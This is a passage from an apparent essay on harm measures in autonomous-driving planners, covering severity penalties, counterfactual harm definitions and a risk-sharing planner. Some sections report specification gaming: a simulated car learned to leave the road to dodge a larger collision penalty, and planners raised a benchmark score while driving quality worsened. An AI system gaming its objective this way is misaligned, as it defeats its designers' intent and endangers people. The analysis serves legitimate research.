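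A compromise is to penalise collisions in proportion to their severity. Tolksdorf and colleagues demonstrate their method with a severity measure based on kinetic energy, which depends on mass and speed and requires no injury records. Braking reduces this energy and therefore the penalty. The same energy does far more damage to a cyclist than to someone protected by a bumper and an airbag, so the designer still has to decide how much more a collision with a cyclist should count.

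### The helmet problem

Even a perfectly accurate harm score can have perverse effects. Goodall imagines a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The rider with the helmet is more likely to survive, so a car that minimises harm hits that rider. If motorcyclists knew this, some might stop wearing helmets. Gerdes and Thornton point out that the same reasoning would make the safest cars the preferred targets.

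The problem also arises in ordinary overtaking. Suppose a helmet halves the expected harm of every option in the running example, and the weight on harm is 2.

| Option | Total cost, no helmet | Total cost, helmet |
|---|---|---|
| Pass at once | 20 | 10 |
| Pass slowly | 18 | 12 |
| Wait until the road widens | 12 | 11 |

The car waits behind the cyclist without a helmet but immediately passes the one wearing a helmet. The expected harm is 1 unit for the first cyclist and 5 units for the second, so the cyclist who took the precaution is in more danger. The calculation is correct and minimises the car's objective function.

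Geisslinger and colleagues' model avoids this problem by leaving helmets out of the calculation, so two cyclists of the same weight score alike. It can still favour hitting a heavier vehicle. If a 1,500 kg car hits another car at a relative speed of 10 m/s, the other car's Δv is 6 m/s if it weighs 1,000 kg and 3.75 m/s if it weighs 2,500 kg. This seems less unfair than the helmet case, because a heavy car protects its owner partly at other people's expense. Hitting the heavier car is also worse for the people in the car that hits it, so the choice depends on how the planner combines the scores of everyone involved.

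A designer could also score every cyclist as if they had no helmet. The car would then wait behind riders with and without helmets, with some extra delay. But in Goodall's forced choice, it would have no basis for choosing between the two riders, even if it could detect which one was more likely to die. Someone committed to minimising harm might reply that the real mistake was to ignore the long-term effect on helmet wearing. That may be right in principle, but no planner can calculate that effect in the time available, so the people who decide what goes into the score have to consider it.

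### Optimising a stand-in

Because harm is hard to estimate, many systems use a surrogate safety measure, a quantity that is easier to calculate and tends to be worse in dangerous situations. The best known is time to collision, the time until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. A car 10 metres behind a cyclist and closing at 5 m/s has a time to collision of 2 seconds. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* lists penalties for a short time to collision and for near misses with pedestrians among the terms researchers use in driving rewards.

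Geisslinger objects that time to collision does not reflect how vulnerable the other person is or how uncertain the prediction is. It also leaves out how violent the collision would be, since a car 40 metres away and closing at 20 m/s has the same time to collision, 2 seconds, as one 20 metres away and closing at 10 m/s. The measure is even less suitable for overtaking, because while the car is alongside the cyclist on a parallel path, the two are not on course to meet, so there is no time to collision to penalise, however small the gap. A car trained on this measure alone could learn to move out early and then pass within centimetres of the cyclist.

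NAVSIM is a benchmark that scores driving plans from 0 to 1. Its score combines checks for collisions and leaving the road with a weighted average of progress, comfort and time to collision. According to *Centaur* (2025), a plan fails the time-to-collision test if, at any point, continuing at the same velocity would lead to a crash within one second. A learner optimising the score therefore gains nothing on this test by increasing its margin from 1.1 seconds to 5.

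*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares planners before and after researchers optimised them for scores of this kind. The benchmark score of the smaller version of one planner, ReCogDrive, rose from 0.863 to 0.905. But its planned heading wobbled more than three times as much, and its score for driving in the correct direction, which has no weight in the benchmark, fell from 0.980 to 0.967. Zhu and colleagues also built 42 pairs of nearly equivalent plans in which one of each pair went the wrong way, by 8.8 metres on average. The mean difference in score was about 0.00002.

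Optimising the score does not always make the rest of the driving worse. The score of another planner, NoRD, rose from 0.738 to 0.846, and its direction and smoothness also improved. Zhu and colleagues point out that NoRD started from a lower score, which left more room for improvement. A stand-in measure may well be a good guide only until a car's obvious faults are fixed.

Grading the penalties by severity can go wrong too. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) describes training a simulated car to cross junctions. When the researchers set a higher penalty for collisions than for traffic violations, as an ethical designer would, the car learned to drive off the road, which carried the smaller penalty. The problem was particularly severe because avoiding a collision took a series of correct actions, while leaving the road was easy. Leaving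 an empty road might be the right choice if a collision were unavoidable, but here the car did so instead of learning to avoid collisions.

The researchers also tried a penalty based on time to collision. The car learned faster at first but ended up driving worse than with their simplest design, possibly because the measure covers only certain kinds of danger. The simplest design gives the same 10-point penalty for a collision, leaving the road, driving on the wrong side or straying from the route. Equal penalties removed the incentive to choose whichever violation had the smaller penalty, but they also treat a crash as no worse than straying from the route.

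### Checking the score against real crashes

Driverless taxis now let researchers compare predicted harm with actual injuries. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had covered 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025. It also cites a study of 25.3 million of Waymo's miles, which found 92% fewer bodily injury insurance claims than for the overall driving population. This is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people, but a fleet-wide total cannot show whether a planner scored any particular manoeuvre correctly.

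Researchers need details of individual crashes to measure harm, but these details can be misleading. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined 2,450 incidents involving automated driving systems (ADS) that companies had reported to the US regulator. It found that towing, a common sign of a serious crash, was a poor one. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, whereas the other party's vehicle was towed in 159. Jang attributes this to operators collecting any car that cannot resume driving itself, however slight the damage.

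Empty cars distort the figures as well. About half of the driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers, so nobody inside it could be injured. From 2021 to 2024, 28% of the more serious driverless crashes involved an injury, compared with 66% for human drivers. When Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, the figure rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference.

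The operators write the descriptions, which can leave out important facts. Jang used a language model to classify them and compared the results with the other data in each report. In 26 crashes, the damage showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model classified only 7 that way. A harm score trained on such descriptions could reproduce the operators' version of events.

Even with perfect records, checking the score for a single manoeuvre would take a long time. Over a million passes of cyclists, a fleet would cause about 10 serious injuries if it always passed at once and about 6 if it always passed slowly. Chance typically shifts such counts up or down by two or three, so a count of 8 would be consistent with either estimate. Near misses are common enough to check the score much sooner, but they are themselves a proxy for harm.

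## Harmed compared with what?

Even a perfectly accurate injury score leaves out what would have happened to people if the car had acted differently. Suppose that the default action, used as the baseline, is braking in lane, and that it would hit 20 people in 100 emergencies. Policy P misses 10 of them and endangers nobody else. Policy Q swerves, which saves all 20 but hits 10 bystanders.

| Policy | People hit | Saved, compared with braking | Hit, but safe under braking |
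|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| P | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Q | 10 | 20 | 10 |

P and Q both injure 10 people, so a penalty on injuries gives them the same total at any weight. Many people would still prefer P, because the bystanders were safe until the car swerved towards them.

The most widely accepted philosophical definition of harm supports this preference. Under the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms someone overall if they would have been better off without it, and benefits them if they would have been worse off. If the car had braked, which is the default, it would have hit the same 10 people that P hits, so P harms nobody. Q harms the 10 bystanders. Counterfactual harm therefore differs from injury, since the people P hits may have broken bones and still be no worse off than if the car had braked.

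### Adding the comparison to the objective

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula a machine can use. The designer supplies a default action and a utility, which scores how good each outcome is for the person affected.

**harm = utility under the default − actual utility, or zero if that is negative**

Benefit is the same difference the other way round. Nobody can observe what the default would have led to, so the formula averages over the possibilities with a structural causal model. This model treats each outcome as the result of the action and some background factors, such as a patient's genes or the grip of the road. To work out what would have happened, it keeps the background factors the same and changes only the action.

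Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Both have a survival rate of 80%, but they say doctors systematically favour treatment 1. Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0, because it never kills anyone. Half of the patients whom treatment 2 kills would have recovered without it, so its expected harm is 0.1.

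Treatment 2 also does more good. It saves 40% of patients from dying of the disease, while treatment 1 saves 30%. Richens and colleagues prove that the difference between benefit and harm always equals the overall gain:

**expected benefit − expected harm = expected utility − expected utility under the default**

For the treatments, 0.3 − 0 and 0.4 − 0.1 both equal 0.3. For P and Q, 10 − 0 and 20 − 10 both equal 10. An objective based only on expected utility will therefore accept one more person harmed for every extra person saved. To change this rate, Richens and colleagues subtract an extra charge for harm:

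**harm-penalised utility = utility − harm aversion × harm**

The harm aversion is a weight that the designer chooses. If each person hit counts as −1 and the harm aversion is 0.5, P scores −10, Q scores −15 and braking scores −20. P scores highest at any positive harm aversion. If P were unavailable, the car would choose Q when the harm aversion was below 1 and would otherwise brake and hit 20 people. In general, a harm aversion of 1 means the car requires two units of benefit for each unit of harm.

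Even a small change in behaviour can prevent a lot of harm. Richens and colleagues applied the formula to a published model of how patients respond to different doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. A dose slightly below the one with the best average effect reduced the expected harm by 90% and the average effect by only 2%. Near the best dose, the average effect hardly changes with the dose, so a slightly lower dose works almost as well on average.

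### Can an ordinary penalty do the same job?

A designer could distinguish P from Q without a causal model by adding a penalty for hitting anyone outside the car's lane. But this rule would fail on an icy bend where braking makes the car slide onto the pavement. The car would hit the people standing there under the default too, so the rule would penalise a manoeuvre for harm it did not cause.

Richens and colleagues prove that every such penalty has a weakness of this kind. Their theorem covers any objective that depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome, which includes all standard objectives in machine learning. For each of these, some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes a needlessly harmful action optimal, even if the system retrains after the change. An action is needlessly harmful if another action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected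 harm. A system that maximises harm-penalised utility never chooses such an action, provided that its harm aversion is positive and its causal model is right.

The proof relies on situations that look the same in the data. Suppose swerving left and swerving right each hit 10 people. In one town, the people hit by swerving left would also have been hit if the car had braked, while those hit by swerving right would have been safe. In another town, the reverse is true. The injury records for each swerve are identical in both towns, so an objective based on those records ranks the swerves in the same order. If it prefers either swerve, it leads to the wrong choice in one of the towns, and if it ranks them equally, it allows the wrong choice in both.

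The theorem assumes that outcomes matter to the person affected. For the default and at least two other actions, the best result of each must be better than the worst result of the others. It also assumes that no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome. Driving easily meets the first assumption, but the second is harder to check. More importantly, the theorem shows only that a damaging change exists, possibly one that no car will ever encounter. It also assumes that nobody revises the objective, but engineers who noticed the problem could rewrite their penalty. The theorem is therefore a good reason to recheck a penalty in each new city, but not evidence that ordinary penalties usually fail.

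Penalising risk is no substitute either. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. An AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a side trade that adds a certain $10, or cancel the investment and return her $80. If the objective penalises the variance of her return, the assistant never makes the side trade, whatever the weight of the penalty. The variance includes market swings that the assistant did not cause, so reducing or cancelling the investment scores better than making the side trade. If the objective instead penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, the assistant makes the side trade once the harm aversion is above about 12.

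### Bob's car

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, propose a different definition and illustrate it with a self-driving car. The car detects a stationary vehicle ahead that it will hit in 8 seconds unless it changes course. The standard for handing over control allows a driver 10 seconds to react, so the car does not alert its driver, Bob. It steers into the safety fence and injures him. If it had done nothing, the crash would have injured both drivers much more severely. Bob says the car harmed him, because with a warning he could have swerved around the vehicle unhurt.

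Instead of a default action, this definition uses a default utility, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

1. The person ends up below the default utility.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The second condition is called contrastive causation. To test it, the modeller changes the action but may keep some other facts as they actually were. Beckers and colleagues give Bob a utility of 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the stationary vehicle. The default utility is 1. The car did not actually hit the stationary vehicle. If the modeller keeps that fact fixed and the car does not steer into the fence, Bob is unhurt. Steering into the fence therefore caused his injury, and the car harmed him.

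It seems odd to hold that fact fixed, since the car avoided the vehicle only by hitting the fence. The method is designed for cases of pre-emption, in which one cause acts just before another would have done the same damage. Suppose a car kills a cyclist a moment before a lorry would have. A simple comparison implies that the car did no harm, because the cyclist would have died anyway, but few people would accept that conclusion. If the modeller holds fixed the fact that the lorry did not hit the cyclist, the car is the cause of death.

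Beckers and colleagues also define strict harm, which requires that the alternative would not in fact have been worse. Doing nothing would have been worse for Bob, so if that was the only alternative, the car harmed him but not strictly. The manufacturer can then admit the harm and argue that it was justified. Bob adds a third option, alerting him. If he is right about his driving, he would then have been unhurt, so the car strictly harmed him. Applying the definition shows that the two sides disagree about which options the car had, but it does not settle the dispute.

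Under Richens and colleagues' formula, how much the car harmed Bob depends on the default action. If the default is to do nothing, the car caused him no harm and a benefit of 0.5. If the default is to alert him, and he would then have had a 30% chance of escaping unhurt and a 70% chance of hitting the vehicle, the expected harm is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and the expected benefit is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

### Where the two definitions disagree

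Richens and colleagues handle pre-emption by leaving out some of the ways an action affects the outcome. In the cyclist's case, they would leave out the car's effect on whether the lorry hits the cyclist. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the modeller choose whichever effects give the desired answer.

Richens and colleagues reply that their rivals' definition counts too many acts as harmful, because it allows any actual fact to be held fixed in the comparison. They describe an officer who decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier during a rescue, and another shoots him because no rescue is attempted. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier. But nothing the officer could have done would have saved him. This seems to be a real flaw,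 and a similar problem could arise for a car in a pile-up where every manoeuvre ends in a collision.

The definitions also differ in how many alternatives they consider. Richens and colleagues compare each action with a single default, whereas Beckers, Chockler and Halpern compare it with every option. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022, expanded in 2026), they apply their definition to the two treatments. Treatment 2 harms the 20% of patients it kills, including those who would have died of the disease. Treatment 1 also leaves 20% dead, and treatment 2 would have cured four-fifths of them, so treatment 1 harms 16% of patients. Richens and colleagues object that treatment 1 never leaves anyone worse off than no treatment, which is the usual comparison for a medicine.

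The comparison between P and Q depends on the definition of harm. Q would have saved the 10 people whom P hits, so P harms 10 people under Beckers and colleagues' definition if the default utility is that of being unhurt. Q harms the 10 bystanders, so the totals are equal again. A designer can restore the difference by setting a lower default for people who were already in the car's path, because the definition allows the default to depend on the context.

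Beckers and colleagues do something similar in a well-known example where a hospital could kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, and use his organs to save five patients. They take each person's current state of health as the default. By that standard, killing Billy harms him, while leaving him alone harms nobody, even though the five patients die.

### Why not add up the expected harm?

A planner would normally multiply each harm by its probability and add up the results. *Quantifying Harm* gives two reasons not to. In the first example, a manufacturer can program its cars to drive at the speed limit, with one fatal crash per million trips, or at 80% of the limit, with half as many. A quick, safe trip has a utility of 1, a slow, safe trip 0.9 and a death −1,000,000. The expected utility is about 0 at the limit and 0.4 at the lower speed, which also has the lower expected harm. But most people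 in the example would rather buy a car that drives at the limit, even after hearing the figures.

Beckers and colleagues explain this by probability weighting, which replaces each probability with the importance people give it. People often treat a familiar small risk, such as a fatal crash, as zero, and exaggerate an unfamiliar one, such as a terrorist attack. If a chance of one in two million counts as zero, driving at the limit is the better choice.

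This may explain what people buy, but it is a poor guide for an ethical penalty term. That example is about a risk drivers accept for themselves, whereas a car passing a cyclist imposes a risk on someone else. In the running example, even the most dangerous pass causes only 10 serious injuries per million encounters. A weighting that rounded such a small probability to zero would remove the penalty, even though a large fleet would still injure people. Beckers and colleagues accept that a policymaker has to consider how people should treat small risks as well as how they do. But they suspect that ignoring some small risks reflects a reasonable willingness to accept the risks of normal life.

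Their second reason is stronger. Total harm is the same whether it is spread at random or falls entirely on one poor minority, so they add a penalty when an identifiable group suffers much more than average. The same question of fairness arises when a car distributes risk among road users.

### Who chooses the default?

Neither side offers a general method for choosing the default. Richens and colleagues leave it to the practitioner, and Beckers and colleagues say that reasonable people can disagree. In the running example, the default matters more than the weight. Suppose that the car minimises delay plus twice the counterfactual harm, and that anyone injured by a safer manoeuvre would also have been injured by a more dangerous one.

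| Default | Harm of passing at once | Harm of passing slowly | Harm of waiting | Car's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 9 | 5 | 0 | Wait |
| Pass slowly | 4 | 0 | 0 | Pass slowly |
| Pass at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | Pass at once |

If the default is to pass slowly, the penalty is equivalent to one on injuries above a limit of 6 units. If the default is to pass at once, the car always does so, even if the penalty has a weight of a million. A manufacturer that measured harm against aggressive human driving could therefore report that its cars harmed nobody. Richens and colleagues' formula gives some protection against this, because the utility can include all injuries and the harm penalty is added to that, so a lenient default removes only the added penalty.

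The choice of default utility can also determine which action counts as less harmful. In *Quantifying Harm*, a doctor can prescribe medication that keeps a patient stable, with a utility of 0.5, or perform surgery that usually cures the patient but occasionally kills them. If the default is full health, surgery has the lower expected harm as long as the chance of death is below one half. If the patient is used to living with the medication and the default is 0.5, surgery has the higher expected harm, because medication causes none.

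Some philosophers think this dependence is part of the concept of harm. Alastair Norcross argues that whether an act counts as harmful depends on the alternative that the context suggests. *Some Acts Really Harm* argues instead that some acts are harmful regardless of context. Richens and colleagues agree with Norcross that the question "was it harmful?" is ambiguous until someone specifies a comparison. For a car, it is safer to assume that harm depends on the comparison, because engineers have to write down a default anyway and others can then criticise it.

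Changing the default from one comparison to the next can also make the comparisons go round in a circle. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a harm rate, the proportion of people who would do worse under one action than under another. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that comparisons based on such proportions can have this problem. Their hypothetical tuberculosis patients have six possible outcomes, ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a complete cure).

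| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1 for one-sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths, 6 for the rest |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on none, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do better on no antibiotics than on weak ones. A manufacturer could run into the same problem if it approved each software update by counting how many people would do worse than under the previous version. After two updates, most people could be worse off than at the start.

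Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average utilities, which are 3.5 for all three treatments. Such comparisons can never form a circle, but average utility cannot distinguish P from Q. Keeping one default for every comparison and measuring the size of each harm, as Richens and colleagues' formula does, also prevents circles.

### Is failing to rescue someone a harm?

If the default is to brake in lane, a car that brakes in lane never causes counterfactual harm, however many people it could have saved. A limit of zero on counterfactual harm would therefore allow the car to hit all 20 people even when P was available.

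Beckers and colleagues make the same criticism of the medical example. If the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so giving no treatment would be better than giving treatment 2. That is true if the doctor only minimises harm, but Richens and colleagues maximise utility minus a penalty, which is the harm multiplied by the harm aversion. Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1 × harm aversion and no treatment scores 0.5, so treatment 2 is better unless the harm aversion exceeds 3. This only partly answers the criticism, because Richens and colleagues tried values of 10 and 100 in their drug-dose example and said a relatively large value is appropriate for medicine. A doctor with a harm aversion of 10 would let half the patients die when treatment 2 could save most of them.

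A duty to help can change the default. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a bystander who doesn't treat a patient only fails to benefit them, while a doctor who doesn't give the standard treatment harms them. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about tips. Withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters can expect one, but not in much of Europe.

A self-driving car is more like the doctor than the bystander, because its manufacturer put it on the road and owes other road users a duty of care. A reasonable default is therefore what a careful driver would do, including braking in time. By that standard, failing to brake for a pedestrian is a harm, but failing to perform a manoeuvre that no careful driver could manage is only a missed benefit. The ordinary penalty on injuries still favours attempting such a manoeuvre.

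### Can a car know what would have happened?

Outcome data usually cannot identify counterfactual harm. A randomised trial of the two treatments would show that half of untreated patients survive and 20% of treated patients die, but not which of the dead would have survived without treatment. The share harmed cannot exceed either figure, so for both treatments it lies between 0 and 20%. Similarly, the totals for P and Q show only that each policy harms between 0 and 10 people. Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit when the causal model is unknown. This ensures that the system does no more harm than the designer accepts, but it treats P as if it were as harmful as Q.

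Counterfactual harm is in some ways easier to estimate for a car's actions than for a doctor's. The car's planner already predicts what would happen if it braked, and the mechanics of braking are much better understood than allergic reactions. In a simulator, engineers can run the same emergency twice with the same random events, changing only the car's action, and compare who is injured. Richens and colleagues mention simulations as an exception for this reason. Training with a penalty on counterfactual harm is therefore feasible, at least where the simulated pedestrians behave realistically.

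On a real road, the main difficulty is predicting how people would have reacted to a different action. If the car had braked instead of swerving, a pedestrian might have jumped back or frozen. No one can check these predictions directly, whereas a prediction of what a cyclist will do next can be checked two seconds later. An error may therefore go unnoticed through millions of miles of driving.

Bob's claim about his own driving is equally hard to verify. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies a related problem in systems that help experts choose an answer. The paper counts harm when an expert would have been right alone but is wrong with the system's help, and aims to keep the average harm below a limit that the user sets. Even there, the data can only narrow the average harm to a range, and that requires certain assumptions.

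A regulator who watches a car drive also cannot work out exactly what it predicted. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves that observing an AI system's behaviour gives only upper and lower bounds on how much harm the system predicts a decision will cause. Investigators would need the internal records of Bob's car to find out whether it had evaluated the option of alerting him.

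### Should designers stop using the concept?

The philosopher Ben Bradley argued in 2012 that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved concepts. According to *Harm* (de Villiers-Botha, 2017), Bradley considers the counterfactual comparative account the most plausible one available but thinks that pre-emption and failures to benefit defeat it. According to *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, counterexamples seem to refute both the counterfactual account and its main rival, which defines harm as causing someone to be in a bad state.

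Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defends the counterfactual account against one of Bradley's examples. Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep them. The account implies that Batman harms Robin by changing his mind. Bradley finds this implausible, but Hanna accepts it. The Joker harms Robin slightly by depriving him of the clubs, and he does so only by changing Batman's mind, so Batman's change of mind must harm Robin too. Hanna suggests that people resist this conclusion because they tend to call an act harmful only if they think it wrong. A definition of harm need not also determine how serious each harm is or whether it was justified.

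Beckers and colleagues reply to Bradley that most of the difficulties come from vague descriptions of what caused what, and that a causal model with an explicit default resolves them. Northcott had already used contrastive causation in *Harm and Causation* (2015) to define harm as being caused to be worse off. These replies are convincing for many of the standard examples. But the two formal definitions still give different answers about P, whose victims Q would have saved, so a formal model has not produced a single concept of harm.

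An engineer could take Bradley's advice and leave out the word "harm". The objective could instead contain one penalty for all injuries and another for injuries to people whom the manoeuvre newly endangered. Both are easier to explain to a regulator than "harm", and together they would make the car prefer P to Q. But "newly endangered" means endangered by this manoeuvre and not by the default, so the engineer would still have to choose a default and predict what would have happened under it.

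## How should the car share risk between people?

A car often cannot make one person safer without putting someone else in more danger. Geisslinger gives the example of a car driving between a lorry and a cyclist. Keeping closer to the lorry puts the car's own passengers at greater risk, because the lorry is much heavier, while keeping closer to the cyclist puts the cyclist at greater risk. A penalty on total harm depends only on the sum, so it treats 10 units of expected harm to one person the same as 1 unit each to ten people.

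Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich built a planner designed to share risk fairly as well as reduce it. An expert group of the European Commission had recommended that cars follow several shared ethical principles, and the planner combines five, one as a limit on risk and four as terms in its cost function.

### How the planner chooses a path

As described earlier, the planner estimates the risk that each candidate path would impose on every road user. Before it compares costs, it sorts the paths into four validity levels, from worst to best:

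1. The car could not physically drive the path.
2. The path leads to a collision.
3. The path exceeds the maximum acceptable risk.
4. The path is valid.

The car takes the cheapest path on the best level available.

The idea behind the limit is that every society accepts some risk in exchange for mobility and should decide openly how much. Speed limits already set such a level indirectly. When several road users could collide with the car, the planner combines the risks to the car for comparison with the limit:

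**combined risk = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)(1 − R₃)…**

Three separate risks of 1% therefore count as 2.97%.

Geisslinger demonstrated the risk limit with a car behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a limit, the car accepted more risk the further its speed fell below its target, and it planned to overtake. With a limit of one in ten million, it stayed behind. This worked only because the planner planned two seconds ahead. One that plans only one second ahead can start to overtake before its calculations include the danger.

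### Four terms in one sum

The limit determines which paths the car may take. How the car shares the remaining risk depends on four terms. In the formulas, n is the number of road users, R₁ to Rₙ are their risks, and H₁ to Hₙ are the harms they would suffer in a collision.

**Total risk: J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n**

Geisslinger and colleagues call this the Bayes principle. It is utilitarian, since a gain for one person can outweigh a loss for another. The car has no data on how many passengers another vehicle is carrying, so each vehicle counts as one road user, and a full bus counts the same as a cyclist.

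Dividing by n keeps the term in the same range in quiet and busy traffic, but it also makes harm to one person count for less when the car detects more road users, even if they are in no danger. In the running example, suppose the weight on J_B is 4 and the car's own risk is zero. With only the car and the cyclist present, n is 2, so one unit of harm to the cyclist counts as much as 2 seconds of delay, and the car waits. If the sensors also detect eight vehicles that are in no danger, n is 10, the same unit counts as much as only 0.4 seconds of delay, and the car passes at once. Summing the risks without dividing by n would prevent this.

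**Equality: J_E = sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs / number of pairs**

This penalty term is the average difference in risk between two road users. It is meant to stop the planner from accepting a very high risk for one person because the total risk is low.

**Worst harm: J_M = (largest H)^γ**

This term comes from the maximin rule, which judges an arrangement by how the worst-off person fares. The philosopher John Rawls used the rule in his theory of justice. In the planner, the term penalises the most severe injury that anyone could suffer, however improbable. The exponent γ, which is at least 1, shrinks the term, which would otherwise be far larger than the others.

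**Responsibility: J_R = r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + rₙRₙ**

Here r runs from 0 (not responsible for the danger) to just below 1. The planner subtracts this term, so the risk to a responsible person counts for less. To assign responsibility, the planner works out where each road user could legally and physically reach in the time available. If a collision could happen only outside that area, the road user must have broken a rule. Motor vehicles also receive a small r at all times because their mass endangers others.

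The complete formula, as it stands in Geisslinger's dissertation, is:

**risk cost = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − (w_B / n) × J_R**

Geisslinger justifies the mixture with three invented choices, in each of which one principle used alone picks an option that many people would reject.

| Principle | Option it picks | Option it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | One person has a 50% chance of harm 1.0, the other is safe | Each has a 50% chance of harm 0.6 |
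| Equality | Both are certain to suffer harm 1.0 | One has a 10% chance of harm 0.1, the other is safe |
| Worst harm | Both are certain to be hurt, with harms of 0.6 and 0.5 | Each has a 50% chance of harm 1.0 |

The equality case is by far the most damaging, because nobody would choose the greatest possible harm for two people over a small chance of a slight injury to one. A utilitarian could defend the first choice, however, and a cautious person might well prefer a certain moderate injury to an even chance of the worst possible one.

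### The test in 2,000 simulated scenes

In a preprint from July 2022, Geisslinger and colleagues compared three versions of the planner in 2,000 scenes from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic scenarios. The ethical version weighted its principles equally, the selfish version minimised only the car's own risk, and the standard version ignored risk. The researchers left out the responsibility term because the other road users followed fixed paths regardless of what the car did.

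The researchers looked at the 100 highest risks that each version produced for each group. The car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish versions, but the ethical version imposed clearly lower risks on others, especially cyclists and pedestrians. In the simulated crashes, however, harm to other road users was similar under the two versions. The researchers attributed this to errors in the risk estimates and the small number of accidents.

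The version that Geisslinger and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2023 has the same five principles and the same number of scenes. *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, a summary by the university's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI), states that selfish planning exposes cyclists to higher risks. The preprint supports that claim, which is about risk and not about how many cyclists were hurt.

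Geisslinger later repeated the test with weights from an online survey (0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for worst harm) and also tested each term alone. The table shows the total of the harm scores from all the simulated crashes.

| Version | Car's occupants | Everyone else | Cyclists and pedestrians among them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
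| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Ethical (all three) | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

This time the ethical version caused less than half as much harm to cyclists and pedestrians as the selfish one, and the harm to the car's occupants rose by only 0.51. But a version that used only the total-risk term protected cyclists and pedestrians almost as well and caused less harm overall. Most of the benefit seems to come from counting other people's risk at all, with little from the equality and worst-harm terms.

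The data are still limited. Nobody can score more than 1, so two very severe collisions could explain the whole difference between 3.41 and 1.50. The scenes also exaggerate the danger. Their designers deliberately made many of them critical, and the other traffic never reacts, so it will drive into the back of a car that slows down.

The limit on risk had a larger effect than the choice between selfish and ethical planning. Adding a limit of one in 100,000 to the ethical version cut total harm from 15.21 to 12.00 but hardly changed each group's share. With a stricter limit of one in a million, total harm was 12.73. Geisslinger suggests that slowing down or stopping to meet the limit could cause crashes in these scenes.

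The planner's code is public as TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*. Wei and Wang (2023) used it to rerun the test in *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* and measured a total harm of 22.35. They then added a penalty for paths whose total risk exceeds a reference level, and improved the network that predicts other people's movements. Total harm fell to 18.16, but harm to cyclists and pedestrians rose from 3.11 to 3.45. Wei and Wang think the weight on their new penalty may have caused this increase, but they made both changes at once and cannot separate the effects. All these results come from simulation. TUM (2023), the university's press office, announced road tests with a research vehicle called EDGAR when the journal article appeared.

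### When equality makes someone worse off

The equality term can lead the planner to endanger somebody without benefiting anyone. Suppose that two paths have the same worst possible harm and take the same time, and that total risk and equality both have a weight of 1.

| | Risk to Ann | Risk to Ben | Average risk | Difference | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
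| Path 2 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.01 | 0.055 |

The planner takes path 2, which quadruples Ann's risk without reducing Ben's. On the road, this could mean driving closer to one cyclist because another is already in danger.

Raising Ann's risk by d raises the average by d/2 but reduces the difference by d, so the cost falls whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on total risk. The threshold is the same with n road users, because adding d to the lowest risk raises the average by d/n and reduces the average difference by 2d/n.

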